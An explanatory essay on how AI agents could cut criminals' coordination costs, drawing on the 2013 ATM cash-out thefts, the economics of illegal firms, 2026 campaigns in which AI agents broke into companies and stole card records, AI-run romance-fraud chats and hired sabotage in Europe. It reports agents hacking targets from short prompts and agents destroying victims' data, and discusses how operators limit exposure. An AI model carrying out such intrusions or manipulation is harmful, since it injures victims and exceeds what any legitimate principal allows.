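# How cheap coordination by AI agents changes crime, detection and deterrence

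## Why does striking many places at once take so many trusted people?

Most crime is the work of one person or a few people in one place. A small share comes in campaigns, which are sets of separate criminal acts that one person or group directs against many victims or in many places. The person or group in charge is the operator, and each act, such as a call, a theft or a false claim, is a local operation. Large campaigns have stayed uncommon partly because they demand skill and, according to economists and criminologists, partly because the operator has to find many people and trust them to do their part and not talk. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as browsers, phones and payment accounts, can take over some of that work. How much this changes crime depends on why operators needed all those people. Two thefts from cash machines are a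 good place to start because prosecutors in New York documented them closely.

### The cash machine thefts of 2012 and 2013

On December 22, 2012, and the night of February 19, 2013, crews with doctored payment cards emptied cash machines in a total of 26 countries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Indicted* (2013). They took about $45 million from two banks, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Oman, and from the firms that processed the banks' cards. The organiser, Turkish hacker Ercan Findikoglu, had run a similar operation in 2011. The table gives the counts from his sentencing, as reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader Of Three Worldwide Cyberattacks Sentenced To 8 Years* (2017).

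| Operation | Countries | Withdrawals | Taken worldwide | Taken in New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 27–28, 2011 | 18 | about 15,000 | about $10 million | not stated |
| December 21–22, 2012 | 20 | about 5,000 | about $5 million | nearly $400,000 |
| February 19–20, 2013 | 24 | about 36,000 | about $40 million | about $2.4 million |

The break-in involved very few accounts. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How do you get $45 million from ATMs?*, the hackers lifted the limits on five card accounts for the December theft and twelve for the February one. Cash-out, the step that turns stolen data or access into money the operator can spend, took far more work. The average withdrawal was a little over $1,100, so taking out $40 million required tens of thousands of visits to a machine, all before somebody at the bank or the processor noticed and shut the accounts.

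That deadline is why the theft needed so many people. If a theft needs W withdrawals, one person makes r of them an hour, and the window stays open for T hours, the operator needs about W / (r × T) people. In February, the eight New Yorkers whom prosecutors first charged made some 2,900 withdrawals in about ten and a half hours, roughly 35 an hour each. At that pace, 36,000 withdrawals in ten hours take about 100 people. Prosecutors later named fourteen members of the New York crew, and if all fourteen were out that night, the worldwide figure rises to about 170. Both figures are rough because nobody knows whether crews in Tokyo or Bucharest worked at New York's speed. At the faster pace, fifteen people could have made the same withdrawals over seven such nights.

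Both thefts went to plan, but arrests followed. Hübner, in *Germany arrests two Dutch citizens in cyber bank heist*, reported for Reuters that German police caught two people withdrawing 170,000 euros in Düsseldorf on the night of the February theft. In New York, bank cameras had filmed the crew. Daly, in *The ATM Heist*, describes one member in a cap with a pizza chain's logo, whose phone held a picture of himself and a friend with a seven-inch stack of cash. Citing a government memo, Daly adds that messages investigators found on a suspect in an unrelated computer fraud may have provided a break in the case. By early May, seven of the eight New York crew members were in custody. The eighth, the crew's leader, had fled to the Dominican Republic, where gunmen killed him in April in an apparent robbery. He had about $100,000 in an envelope.

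German police arrested Findikoglu in Frankfurt in December 2013. By the time he pleaded guilty in 2016, courts had convicted "dozens of other members" of the organisation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader Of Global Cybercrime Campaigns Pleads Guilty*. He got eight years in prison and an order to repay $55 million. Two of the New York cashers got 34 and 22 months, according to the department's *Three Members Of New York Cell Of International Cybercrime Organization Sentenced*.

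Scientific American's *Hackers indicted for 12-hour ATM attack that netted $9 million* covers an earlier theft of this kind, which drained more than 2,100 machines in at least 280 cities. Still, a Secret Service agent told the court in the New York case that successful operations of this sort were "rare events", and named coordination, patience and technical skill among the reasons.

### What coordination costs

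Coordination cost is everything it takes to recruit, vet, instruct, synchronise and pay the people a crime needs, and to keep them quiet. Some of this is money, but much of it is time and the risk that comes with every conversation.

Criminals mostly recruit people they already know. The pair in Düsseldorf were a 56-year-old woman and her 35-year-old son, according to DutchNews.nl's *German police appeal for Dutch help in tracing cash card gang* (2013). The seven New Yorkers arrested all lived in Yonkers, most were in their early twenties, and two drove school buses. Jack Rhysider retells the case on his podcast *Darknet Diaries*, openly guessing at the missing details. In his version, the leader called friends from high school, and one of them brought in fellow drivers. But an organiser soon runs out of family and school friends, and they tend to live in the same town. To reach 24 countries,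 the organiser needed people who had their own friends there.

Vetting means finding out whether a recruit will turn up, whether he will hand over the money and whether he is a police officer. Lawful employers can ask for references, but criminals have only poor substitutes. In *The Organization of Illegal Markets*, the economist Peter Reuter (1985) passes on a story about an undercover policeman who rose very fast in a New York "numbers" bank, an illegal lottery. He put his rise down to arriving on time at the right place. His employers were short of reliable staff, and their vetting had not revealed who he was.

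The cash machine thefts took little instruction, which probably helped them grow so large. A casher needed only a card, a code and a starting time. Other crimes require more. A convincing telephone fraud, for example, takes training, practice and somebody who speaks the victim's language.

Getting the crews to start together was harder. A crew that started an hour early could have alerted the bank and ruined the operation for the others, and a crew that started late would have found the accounts closed. So the organisers had to reach every crew at once, across time zones, and rely on young men with day jobs to be in the right place at the right time.

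The cashers also held the money first and owed the organisers their share. The organisers stayed inside the processors' networks and counted the withdrawals as they happened, so they could compare what each crew had taken with what it sent back. Daly noticed that one man's withdrawals on Broadway and on Third Avenue each came to exactly $12,045, and suspected that the organisers had asked for such routines to make cheating easier to spot. Even an honest crew had to move the cash. Three members flew to Bucharest with some $300,000, by Daly's account; the U.S. Department of Justice's *Alleged Mastermind of Global Cybercrime Campaigns Extradited to the United States* (2015) mentions a delivery to Romania of about $100,000. Others took roughly $800,000 to Florida by bus, in luggage, and somebody photographed the money, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five New Arrests In $45 Million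 International Cyberheist Case*.

Silence is the only thing an organizer still needs from his crew after the job ends. A casher finished work by half past one in the morning, but the police could use what he knew about his accomplices for years. When Findikoglu learned that police had arrested a New York casher, he told an associate to destroy evidence, but he could not erase what the casher remembered.

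### Why illegal firms stay small

Lawful businesses face most of these difficulties too, but some can still employ a million people because they rely on other institutions. Courts enforce their employment contracts, auditors vouch for their books, and banks lend on the strength of those books. Strangers know what to expect from their brands. Reuter argues that illegality removes all of these supports at once.

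Policy was based on the belief that the Mafia monopolized bookmaking, the numbers game and loansharking in New York. Reuter studied these markets using police files, seized records and interviews with police, prosecutors and informants. In *Disorganized Crime* (1983), he concluded that small and often short-lived businesses filled them. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed badly, because it could neither identify nor coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could turn to.

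The explanation, which Reuter set out at length two years later, starts from three facts about an illegal business. No court will enforce its contracts, the police may seize its assets whenever they find them, and everyone in it risks prison. Everyone therefore wants to limit who knows about their involvement. Most of the argument that follows also depends on Reuter's assumption that a minor figure can usually stay free by informing on a more important one. (A later section covers how such bargains affect deterrence.) This makes employees a threat to their boss, who gains nothing by informing on them.

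This makes staff "a major threat to the entrepreneur", in Reuter's words, and he describes several defences. The boss can split the business into segments so that few people know him, but this takes more management. Paying above the market rate gives staff something to lose, but it reduces his profit. To rule by fear, he has to hire toughs and build a reputation, and then pay his staff extra for the risk of being punished by mistake, since criminals don't wait for proof. Relatives are more loyal, but he has a limited number of them.

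Each defence costs more as the group grows. A worker in an illegal firm is in danger from his colleagues as well as from the police, because any of them could name him. The larger the group, the higher the wage each member will want. A lawful factory's hundredth worker often costs less to employ than its tenth, but in Reuter's account the hundredth accomplice, a person who knowingly helps commit the crime, costs more and also raises the wage that the other ninety-nine want.

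Difficulty in borrowing and in building a reputation also limits an illegal firm's growth. A lender has no reliable accounts to inspect, cannot recover collateral through a court, and may lose everything if his one contact goes to prison, so the firm mostly funds its growth from its own profits. Advertising does more harm than good, because the police see it too and rivals can copy the firm's name with impunity. Any goodwill belongs to the individuals whom customers know. The firm tends to end with its founder, whose career is likely to be short. Letizia Paoli's *The paradoxes of organized crime* similarly finds no built-in tendency towards large criminal enterprises in illegal markets.

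Reuter's argument may apply only partly to a one-night theft, because he was writing about businesses that sell something week after week. He claims only that illegality makes firms smaller than they would otherwise be, and he allows exceptions, chiefly where a single corrupt police force can protect one favoured firm. His wage figures seem to count against the idea that silence is expensive. In the mid-1970s a numbers clerk earned about $200 a week, without benefits, when a bank teller earned about $175. But penalties for numbers were low, so employers had little need to pay for silence. A theft campaign needs no customers and little credit, which removes two of the obstacles that illegal businesses face. However, its members lack the prospect of working together next month, which helps keep an ongoing business stable.

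The cash machine thefts fit this pattern rather well, even though they involved a hundred or more people in two dozen countries. The thieves worked in many small crews of friends or relatives, which a handful of go-betweens joined together for a night, rather than as one large organization. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Members Of New York Cell Of Cybercrime Organization Plead Guilty*, the chief prosecutor in Brooklyn aptly called it a "criminal flash mob".

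### How much trust do offenders need?

Prosecutors repeatedly described the people between Findikoglu and the crews as "trusted". Criminologists often use the word too, sometimes as if it were a complete explanation. In *Organized Crime and Trust*, von Lampe and Johansen (2004) asked what it means and whether criminal networks depend on trust. Drawing on their research into cigarette smuggling in Germany and illegal alcohol in Norway, they argued that trust can rest on knowing a person, on the person's reputation, on membership of a group considered reliable, or on confidence in some wider system. Trust based on knowing a person takes years to build, much longer than trust based on a shared home town, which can be established with one question.

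They also found offenders who worked together with little trust of any kind, some because they were careless or needed the money badly enough to take the chance. This matters for any argument that starts from the scarcity of trusted people, because an operator needs people to behave as agreed, and trust is only one way to get that. The live tally of withdrawals was another, since an organiser who can see every transaction does not have to believe what a crew leader tells him about the take. Repetition also helped. The New Yorkers had handled under $400,000 in December and delivered the organisers' share in person before the organisers let them work on the February accounts.

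Monitoring lets an operator check that cashers hand over the money and act on time. It does very little to keep them from talking to the police, since no dashboard shows what a casher tells a detective. The risk that someone talks depends mostly on how many people are involved, and the effect of adding people is easy to calculate.

### The arithmetic of exposure

Suppose n accomplices know enough to expose the operator, and each has the same probability p of doing so, whether by informing, by boasting or by getting caught with the wrong photograph. Each one stays safe with probability 1 − p. If they behave independently, all n stay safe with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, and so the chance that at least one of them exposes the scheme is

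P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 2%, the risk of a leak is about 10% with 5 accomplices, passes one half at 35, and reaches 64% at 50 and 87% at 100. To run a crew of 50 at the risk of a crew of 5, an operator has to bring p down to about 0.2%, which means finding ten times as many accomplices, each a tenth as likely to leak. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured p for crimes like these, but for any fixed p above zero, a large enough group will almost certainly leak.

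Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions, because accomplices share risks. They use the same phones, stand under the same cameras and quarrel over the same money. If a single event would expose all of them or none, a group of fifty would face the same 2% risk as one person. Real groups lie somewhere between that case and full independence. But Reuter points out that people in a bigger group have more colleagues to fear, and so more reason to talk first. In that case p grows with n, and the formula understates the risk.

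The other assumption is that every accomplice can expose the operator, which criminals work hard to prevent. An operator could split the same 50 people into ten cells of five and be known only to the ten cell leaders. If a member's betrayal stops at the cell leader, only the leaders can expose the operator, and the risk drops from 64% to 18%. Betrayal often goes further, because an arrested leader has the most to offer the police. If leaders who are betrayed by their own members give up the operator half the time, each cell has about a 5.8% chance of exposing the operator, and the total risk across ten cells is about 45%. If those leaders always talk, the risk is 64% again.

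Cells protect an organizer only to the extent that their leaders refuse to give him up. Findikoglu had at least two layers between himself and the cashers, a trusted group and then the crew leaders, and police caught him nearly nine months after the first New York arrest. The layers did not protect the cashers, and prosecutors did not say publicly whether the cashers led police to him.

Cells also slow down messages, let errors go unnoticed, and leave the operator dependent on people he has never vetted. *The Efficiency/Security Trade-off in Criminal Networks* (Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit, 2007) compares a Montreal drug-importing network with the network behind the attacks of September 11, 2001. The drug traffickers needed a steady flow of deals and payments, so they kept lines of communication short and ran much of the communication through a busy core, which left that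 core exposed. The hijackers were working towards a single act that was still far off, so sparse, indirect contact was enough. The paper concludes that groups give up more security the sooner and more often they have to act.

This trade-off is especially hard on a campaign that strikes many places at once. The preparation can be slow and secretive, and the hackers in the cash machine thefts spent months on theirs. But on the night of the strike, dozens of crews have to act together within hours, so the operator must either talk to many people quickly or rely on go-betweens, who then know a great deal.

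### Where AI agents come in

An AI agent changes this calculation because it can do organising work without adding to n. It can write instructions in any language, keep a timetable across time zones, compare what each crew has taken with what it has sent, and chase any shortfall at any hour. It needs no share of the money, has no friends or relatives to confide in, and cannot be offered a shorter sentence by a prosecutor. If agents could replace 45 of 50 accomplices, the same arithmetic at p = 2% would cut the operator's risk from 64% to about 10%, though the formula leaves out the agent's stored records, which can also give the operator away. But go-betweens and bookkeepers were a minority in the 2013 thefts. Most of the people involved were there to collect cash from machines, which software cannot do. An operator with agents still has to find people for that part, perhaps strangers hired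 online, or choose crimes that need no physical work. The next section covers how much of the remaining work agents already do, including in card theft.

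## Whose work can an AI agent already do?

A large criminal campaign needs a scout to find targets, a skilled technician to break into them, a manager to keep everyone on schedule, and a money handler to turn the takings into cash. If the victims have to be talked into something, it also needs callers, and a translator if the callers don't speak the victims' language. In 2026 AI agents did the technician's job at well over a hundred companies, along with much of the scouting. There is less evidence about agents as callers, and most of it comes from text chats. There is no evidence from the campaigns described below that an agent turned stolen data into money.

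### Four campaigns of 2026

Most of what anyone knows about AI agents breaking into computer systems comes from security companies. Gambit Security, an Israeli company, published the first of the four cases in September, and Constantin (2026) summarises its findings in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*. In October, Satter's Reuters report *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) covered a hacker whom Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had watched at work. Two more cases came out in November. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator with 12 agents, and ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) covers a theft that the security company SOCRadar uncovered.

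| Found by | Active | Tried | Broken into | Taken | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambit | from July; busiest September 10–15 | 105 attack projects in those six days | at least 27 companies | over 600,000 card records | $12,000–18,000 in all |
| NorForge | from September 25 | over 1,200 websites | over 100 companies | unknown | about $5,000 in model fees |
| SOCRadar | November 17–25 | 26 payment and affiliate providers | three processors lost card data; others exposed | 737,793 card numbers | about $3 a scan |
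| Acronis | reported November 4 | hundreds of organisations in 11 countries | universities and emergency services | medical and personal data | not stated |

The low prices in the headlines are for attempts, whether or not they succeed. Gambit's $25 is the average cost of scanning one target for weaknesses, and single scans ranged from about $3 to $79. The whole campaign cost roughly $440 to $670 for each of the 27 companies broken into, or less if we also count the hundred or so other websites where Gambit found card-copying code. SOCRadar's $3 is likewise the price of one run. *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Payment Cards From Three Payment Processors* (Faisal, 2026) reports a bill of $75.77 for 24 runs. Bureau of AI's *Hackers used Strix and Cairn AI tools to breach payment providers* puts the operator's total spending on models at $230.03, or about $77 for each of the three processors that lost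 card data, not counting servers or the operator's own time.

Agents often fail, as they did in about eleven of every twelve attempts in the October case. A human crew would have wanted to be paid for the failed attempts too, but each agent attempt cost only about $4, so the operator could ignore the failures.

The successful break-ins typically took around 23 hours each. For 100 companies, that is about 2,300 hours of work, which would take one person more than a year at 40 hours a week. The agents did it in three weeks by working on several sites at once. The organisers of the 2013 cash machine thefts also had too many jobs and too little time, and they solved this by using more cashers, whereas the operator here only had to pay for more agents.

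The operators got very different results for their money. All 600,000 card records in Gambit's case came from two of the 27 companies. The farm equipment maker Deere told Reuters it had no indication that the October hacker reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the hacker had hit a standalone site with product support pages. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took from any of the victims. Nearly half of SOCRadar's 737,793 card numbers had expired, and only 184,965 came with the security code that many online shops ask for.

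### One operator or several?

The September and October cases may be the work of one person rather than two. Both operators typed short instructions in Chinese and targeted companies that sell online. Both used Cairn, an open-source platform that coordinates agents towards a goal, and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek as well as Anthropic's Claude. The October hacker's campaign began on September 25, three days after Gambit published its findings, which would fit someone starting again on a new server after losing the old one to a security company.

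This evidence is not conclusive, because Cairn is free and anyone can buy access to the models. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre Fagerland, 2026) reports more than 20 exposed control panels that were probably in criminal use, and *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* (Arghire, 2026) counts at least three separate groups or individuals behind the activity. Satter mentions Gambit's case and NorForge's in the same article but does not connect them. Gambit has not tied its operator to any named group or country.

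The November theft raises the same doubt about whether its operator has already been counted, because SOCRadar's operator used two of the three agent frameworks from Gambit's case and also went after card data. SOCRadar has not named anyone either. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn to get access or data at 10 of at least 19 targets, and they too could be people already counted. Acronis' operator is the most clearly distinct from the others, being based in Taiwan and mostly limited to much weaker models.

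So the number of break-ins is more certain than the number of operators. The dates of the September and October campaigns do not overlap, so they are separate sets of break-ins even if one person ran both. A few companies could still be on both lists. As few as two operators might have run the four campaigns in the table.

Even the claim that there was only one operator is partly an inference. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) attributes the whole of Gambit's case to a single operator, which is plausible given the small number of typed instructions. But logs don't show who was typing, and two or three people taking turns at a keyboard would leave much the same record.

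### How the campaigns came to light

In the published accounts, evidence on the operators' own machines exposed them, and no accomplice informed on any of them. Gambit recovered the server used to stage one operator's attacks and reconstructed the campaign from the logs. SOCRadar found a server open to the internet that held both the agents' session histories and the stolen card numbers. Fagerland searched the web for Cairn panels that their owners had accidentally left open, found about two dozen in malicious use, and watched break-ins as they happened for a couple of weeks. Acronis examined another operator's entire set-up.

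Agents record nearly everything they do, so an operator who is careless with the records leaves a detailed account of the crime.

The known cases are therefore a biased sample, because they come from operators whose carelessness exposed them. More careful operators using the same agents would not appear in any of these reports, and nobody knows how many there are. The bias may also distort estimates of what operators can do, because careful ones might be better at the stages that went badly or don't appear in the known cases, such as getting paid.

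### The scout and the technician

The evidence is strongest for the technician's role. In Gambit's case, when the agents got in, they usually did so within a day, and often within a few hours. After watching the October campaign, Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, dropped his assumption that hacking agents would need at least some supervision. The operator gave instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters, and the agents did the rest. "It's not script kiddie stuff," Fagerland told Reuters, using the trade term for beginners who run other people's tools without understanding them.

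The same agents now look for weak points and break in, so scouting has become hard to separate from the technical work. In one October case, agents found no weakness in a big company's main site, then searched for its other systems and got in through one of them. Humans still chose whom to attack, at least in outline. The operator in SOCRadar's case pointed the agents at 26 providers, and the October hacker picked online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

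Acronis recorded a case in which the operator gave AI agents more discretion, telling them to work on their own and not to ask questions. The agents then skipped a Honduran military base, among other targets, because they judged it to be outside the assignment. A human scout who wanted a share of the proceeds would probably have asked the operator whether to include it.

In that campaign, the commercial models helped build the operator's infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks themselves. The operator fell back on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run out of the developer's sight. These were less effective and short of computing power. They made frequent mistakes, reported things that were not there, and produced more material than one person could go through. The operator still broke into universities and emergency services and took medical records.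 But an operator's results depend heavily on which models he can get to do the work. A later section discusses how much the companies behind those models can see.

Better models made mistakes too. In Gambit's case, the agents' clean-up routines destroyed some of the victims' data. A thief who is secretly copying card numbers has good reason to keep the shop running normally, and an employee who wiped its records would have had to explain why.

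An earlier case shows how quickly work shifted from human operators to AI. In April, The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) described an operation that had scanned millions of targets and broken into more than 900. An automated pipeline did the scanning and the break-ins. The operator used AI tools to support the pipeline and organise the work, but still sorted through the access gained and checked the stolen data. By September, the operator in the Gambit case was typing only a few prompts per target, with a total of 1,951 over 260 sessions. In November, according to Faisal, the operator in the SOCRadar case started each assessment with a single prompt.

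SOCRadar's logs clearly show that agents found the weaknesses, but SOCRadar has only medium confidence that agents also extracted the stolen card data.

### The manager and the translator

Gambit's operator used an agent to run the campaign. The agent had 121 "skills", or stored routines for particular jobs, 78 of them for attacks, and it also broke into some targets directly. Acronis' operator split the work among 12 agents, whose roles sometimes overlapped. Some built and maintained the equipment, while others searched for weaknesses and attacked. The agents sent this operator too many reports, and the operator had no time to read them.

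But these agents did not do the managing that made criminal groups hard to run. They had no crew, so they had nobody to recruit, vet or keep quiet, and no quarrels over shares to settle. The campaigns are therefore good evidence that break-ins no longer need a crew, but very weak evidence that an agent could run one. A crime that still needs thirty people in thirty places would test a quite different kind of management.

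Much the same is true of translation. Somebody typing in Chinese attacked shops in four countries with no reported help from an interpreter, and 79% of the card numbers in Gambit's case belonged to American cardholders. This is an easy case because websites can be attacked without a conversation. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, a study of underground forums, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) argue that the larger effect could come in markets where people have to talk. Cybercriminals have tended to do business with others who speak their language, so better translation would widen their choice of partners, customers and victims.

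### The money handler

The organisers of the February 2013 thefts took about $40 million with only twelve card accounts, because they had crews withdrawing the money from cash machines. The operator described by SOCRadar had 737,793 card numbers but no known income from them. The card numbers were packaged in the layout that stolen-card shops use, which suggests a plan to sell them, but SOCRadar has not seen them on the market.

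The other cases stop at about the same point. One of the hackers Fagerland watched tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange, where theft would have led much more directly to payment, but Satter reports only the attempt. Hughes and colleagues found no market on the forums for AI services that automate cash-out, even though older tools could in theory have automated much of that work.

Selling the data passes the problem to the buyer, who must use the cards before the banks cancel them. At some point a person usually has to receive a parcel, open an account or stand at a machine. The next section covers where such people might come from.

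### Fraud by conversation

In romance-baiting, a fraudster builds an intimate relationship with someone by text over weeks, then steers the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Unlike breaking into a shop's website, this takes a large staff, because somebody has to keep writing to each victim. Criminal syndicates run it as an industry, with thousands of workers whom they have trafficked into compounds and force to write the messages. Because the syndicates confine these workers, they don't need to find people they can trust.

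Gressel and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders and five victims to learn how much of that labour a language model could do. They estimate that 87% of the labour in these organisations is routine conversation that follows set procedures, which makes it well suited to automation. They also found that the organisations already use language models widely.

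If automating that share of the work removed the need for the same share of workers, a compound of 100 people could run with 13. With the last section's illustrative 2% chance that each person betrays the operation, the risk of exposure would fall from 87% to about 23%. Captives are probably more likely than willing accomplices to talk once they get out, and 145 insiders did talk to the researchers.

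In the second part of the study, an experiment, 22 participants texted with human operators and an AI agent for a week without knowing which was which. They came to trust the agent more, and a gap at least that large would occur less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference (p = 0.007). When the chat partner eventually asked them to do something, 46% complied with the agent and 18% with the human.

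With only 22 participants, a handful of different decisions would have shrunk the gap in compliance considerably. The experiment also lasted only a week, which is short compared with a real scam, and researchers can't ethically ask participants for their savings. Someone may do a small favour for a pleasant stranger and still refuse to wire him $50,000. The experiment does show that an agent can keep up a friendly, convincing conversation for days with people who have no particular reason to suspect it, which is most of what the compounds pay or force people to do.

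People who try to make money this way are less impressed. On the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, one member who sells fake intimacy claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice and, in a few cases, to hold live video calls using a fake face. But another warned that a complicated question soon exposes the AI. A third, writing about computer-generated influencers in late 2023, guessed that if 5,000 members copied the idea, 4,995 would fail. Some complained that their targets had become wary of anything that looked automated, or had started their own relationships with chatbots. In the third quarter of 2025, one member advised somebody who worked with a real woman to advertise that fact and charge more.

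These complaints are compatible with the experiment. Gressel and colleagues measured how one agent did with people who were not expecting it, while the forum members were describing a market in which everybody has the same tool. If agents make it easy for every fraudster to charm people, victims learn to discount charm. The section on which crimes become common discusses how much this reduces profits.

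The caller in the strict sense, who phones people, is the worst documented of the roles. Forum members have discussed voice cloning fairly steadily for a long time, but much of that discussion is sharing news stories. Hughes and colleagues found no real discussion of successful voice or video fraud against businesses, and suspect that it is the work of more professional groups than those that post in public. Europol, the European Union's police agency, warned in its 2025 threat assessment, *The changing DNA of serious and organised crime*, that fully autonomous AI could open the way to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI. None of the cases above goes that far, since in each a person chose the goal and stood to profit.

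### What the underground was saying

If agents were transforming crime, the people who trade criminal tools and advice should be talking about it. Hughes and colleagues looked for such discussions in CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, going back more than 15 years.

They searched it for AI-related words and kept the threads that began in or after November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. This gave them 97,895 threads up to December 10, 2025, and 175,290 in total once they extended the search to July 10, 2026. Software grouped the threads by topic. Two researchers then closely read 3,203 threads from the first period, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions. For 2026, they read another 575. They also had a language model pick out relevant threads. About eight in ten of its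 picks were relevant, but it nearly always miscategorized them, and its selection misrepresented what members were mostly doing.

They described two possible futures to measure against. The extreme case is the "stand-alone complex", named after the Japanese animated series *Ghost in the Shell*. In it, agents become good enough for somebody to sell a packaged system that does the work of a criminal gang, and a single buyer can start it and live off the proceeds. People would still have work to do, since home-made systems break and rivals and police interfere, but the whole industry would reorganise around automation. The modest case is "vibercrime", from "vibe coding", which means getting software written by describing what you want. Skilled criminals save some time, beginners turn out a lot of bad code, and the business goes on much as before.

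They found something closer to vibercrime. Beginners got little out of the tools because they could not tell when the code was wrong. Experienced members used AI much as other programmers do, for routine jobs and error messages. The people who benefited most were already running automated schemes with tiny margins, such as junk websites funded by advertising, large networks of fake social media accounts, and some kinds of romance scam. From January 2026, coding assistants became standard tools, and a new kind of post appeared in which someone announces a finished project and then complains that it makes no money.

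Their explanation is economic. Success in cybercrime depended far more on dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out than on technical skill, because most cybercriminals could already buy or copy ready-made tools. The authors found almost no discussion of agents taking over that dull work. They also think the safeguards on commercial models add enough friction to keep many schemes small. In effect, they advise governments and industry not to panic.

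The argument relies heavily on an absence of evidence. People who find something that works may keep it to themselves, and the collection does not cover closed or invitation-only groups. Hughes and colleagues answer that criminal innovations have usually produced a secondary trade in tools, guides and support, and that they would have expected to see one. That inference is reasonable for an innovation that has had time to spread, but much weaker for one that is only a few months old.

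The later campaigns suggest that the study's findings may be out of date. Its forum data end on July 10, 2026. Gambit's case began that month, and the other three came to public notice in October and November. Satter reports that the intelligence company Bitsight said in mid-October that discussion of how to use autonomous agents was surging on criminal forums. The study had looked for nearly the same sign and had not found it.

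The reports of all four campaigns come from security companies, which, as Hughes and colleagues point out, have an incentive to present a small experiment as a major trend. The October case has additional support, because Reuters identified the victims from the hacker's own activity and several of them acknowledged an incident.

The study's finding that agents were doing little of the technical work of break-ins was out of date within months, but its economic argument has held up better. If technical skill was never the main bottleneck, making it nearly free should produce many break-ins but less money than the number of victims suggests. The known cases roughly fit that pattern so far.

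It is less clear what these cases show about beginners. Either a novice or an expert might write an instruction of fewer than 100 characters. Acronis' operator built a system that many professionals would envy, while others left their servers open to anyone. The stand-alone complex also requires someone to sell the finished package to people who could not have built it. Cairn's author gives it away and says it was not designed for hacking, and the two dozen malicious copies that Fagerland found fall far short of an industry. Hughes and colleagues did allow that the real innovation might instead come from people who are mainly interested in AI and have had little to do with the old hacking forums.

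## Can strangers hired online do the physical work?

Some parts of a crime, such as setting fire to a warehouse or collecting a parcel, still need a person to be there. The organisers of the 2013 thefts used crews of friends and relatives. An operator today might instead hire taskers, people who do a single errand for pay and may not know that it serves a crime. If strangers can do the work well enough, the operator would not need trusted accomplices even for the physical part of a campaign. The best evidence on whether they can comes from the sabotage campaign that Russia has organised across Europe since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, in which the recruiters were human.

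### Sabotage for hire

European countries have expelled more than 600 Russian operatives since 2018, which left Moscow short of its own people for attacks abroad, Dominika Hajdu told Jessica Daly for *Russia’s Criminal Army Strikes Europe From Within in a Wave of Attacks*. Hajdu co-wrote a study of the attacks for two research institutes, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC in Bratislava, which keep a joint list of incidents. In ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), the list has 151 incidents from February 2022 to February 2026 and 172 identified perpetrators. The incidents range from graffiti to arson, parcel bombs and an explosion on a railway line. Poland had 31, the most of any country.

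The researchers add an incident to their list only when a completed investigation or other evidence lets them "confidently" attribute it to Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). This keeps out weak cases, but it also means that incidents are added late and the list is incomplete. Of the 41 incidents in the latest update, 21 dated from 2024 or earlier. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, and they rarely find out who was responsible.

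About 95% of the perpetrators had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Nearly all of them worked for money, including most of the 26 who clearly supported the Kremlin. Forty-four had criminal records and 11 were under 18. Around half lived in another country, travelled in for the job and left straight afterwards.

Only some of these recruits were strangers hired online. Recruiters found many of them through Telegram and TikTok, but friends, relatives and prison contacts brought in others. Some Ukrainian refugees heard from an old acquaintance who had stayed in occupied territory and now worked for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

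Most recruits were paid little. Pay ranged from under $10 to more than $10,000, and some Moldovans took jobs for as little as $58, according to Jessica Daly. Travelling recruits typically got a few hundred euros. Committed supporters earned several thousand, probably because they were willing to attempt bigger attacks. Handlers often started a recruit on a small, simple errand, then offered more serious work for more pay. These first errands let an operator who can't ask for references find out, for very little money, who turns up and follows instructions.

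### How often did it work?

*Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (Vlasenko, 2025) reports that, of the first 110 incidents on the list, the perpetrators carried out 89 and the authorities foiled 21, a failure rate of 19%. There is no matching figure for all 151 incidents. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because intelligence services don't always disclose the plots they stop, and researchers can't count recruits who back out before doing anything.

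An attack can also go ahead and fail. In September 2024 a GRU network twice tried to burn equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplies Ukraine's army. Two men made the first attempt, and two others came from Spain for the second but failed to set the equipment alight. The network also included an intermediary in Spain and a Cuban whose only job was to inspect the damage, because the organisers could not rely on the others' reports. The attempts on this one company involved at least six people.

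ICCT found that roughly 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, contrary to the popular picture of a lone "single-use" agent. The list has little more than one identified perpetrator per incident. That is partly because some groups struck several times, but the police have probably also missed many of the perpetrators' partners.

### A conversation with a recruiter

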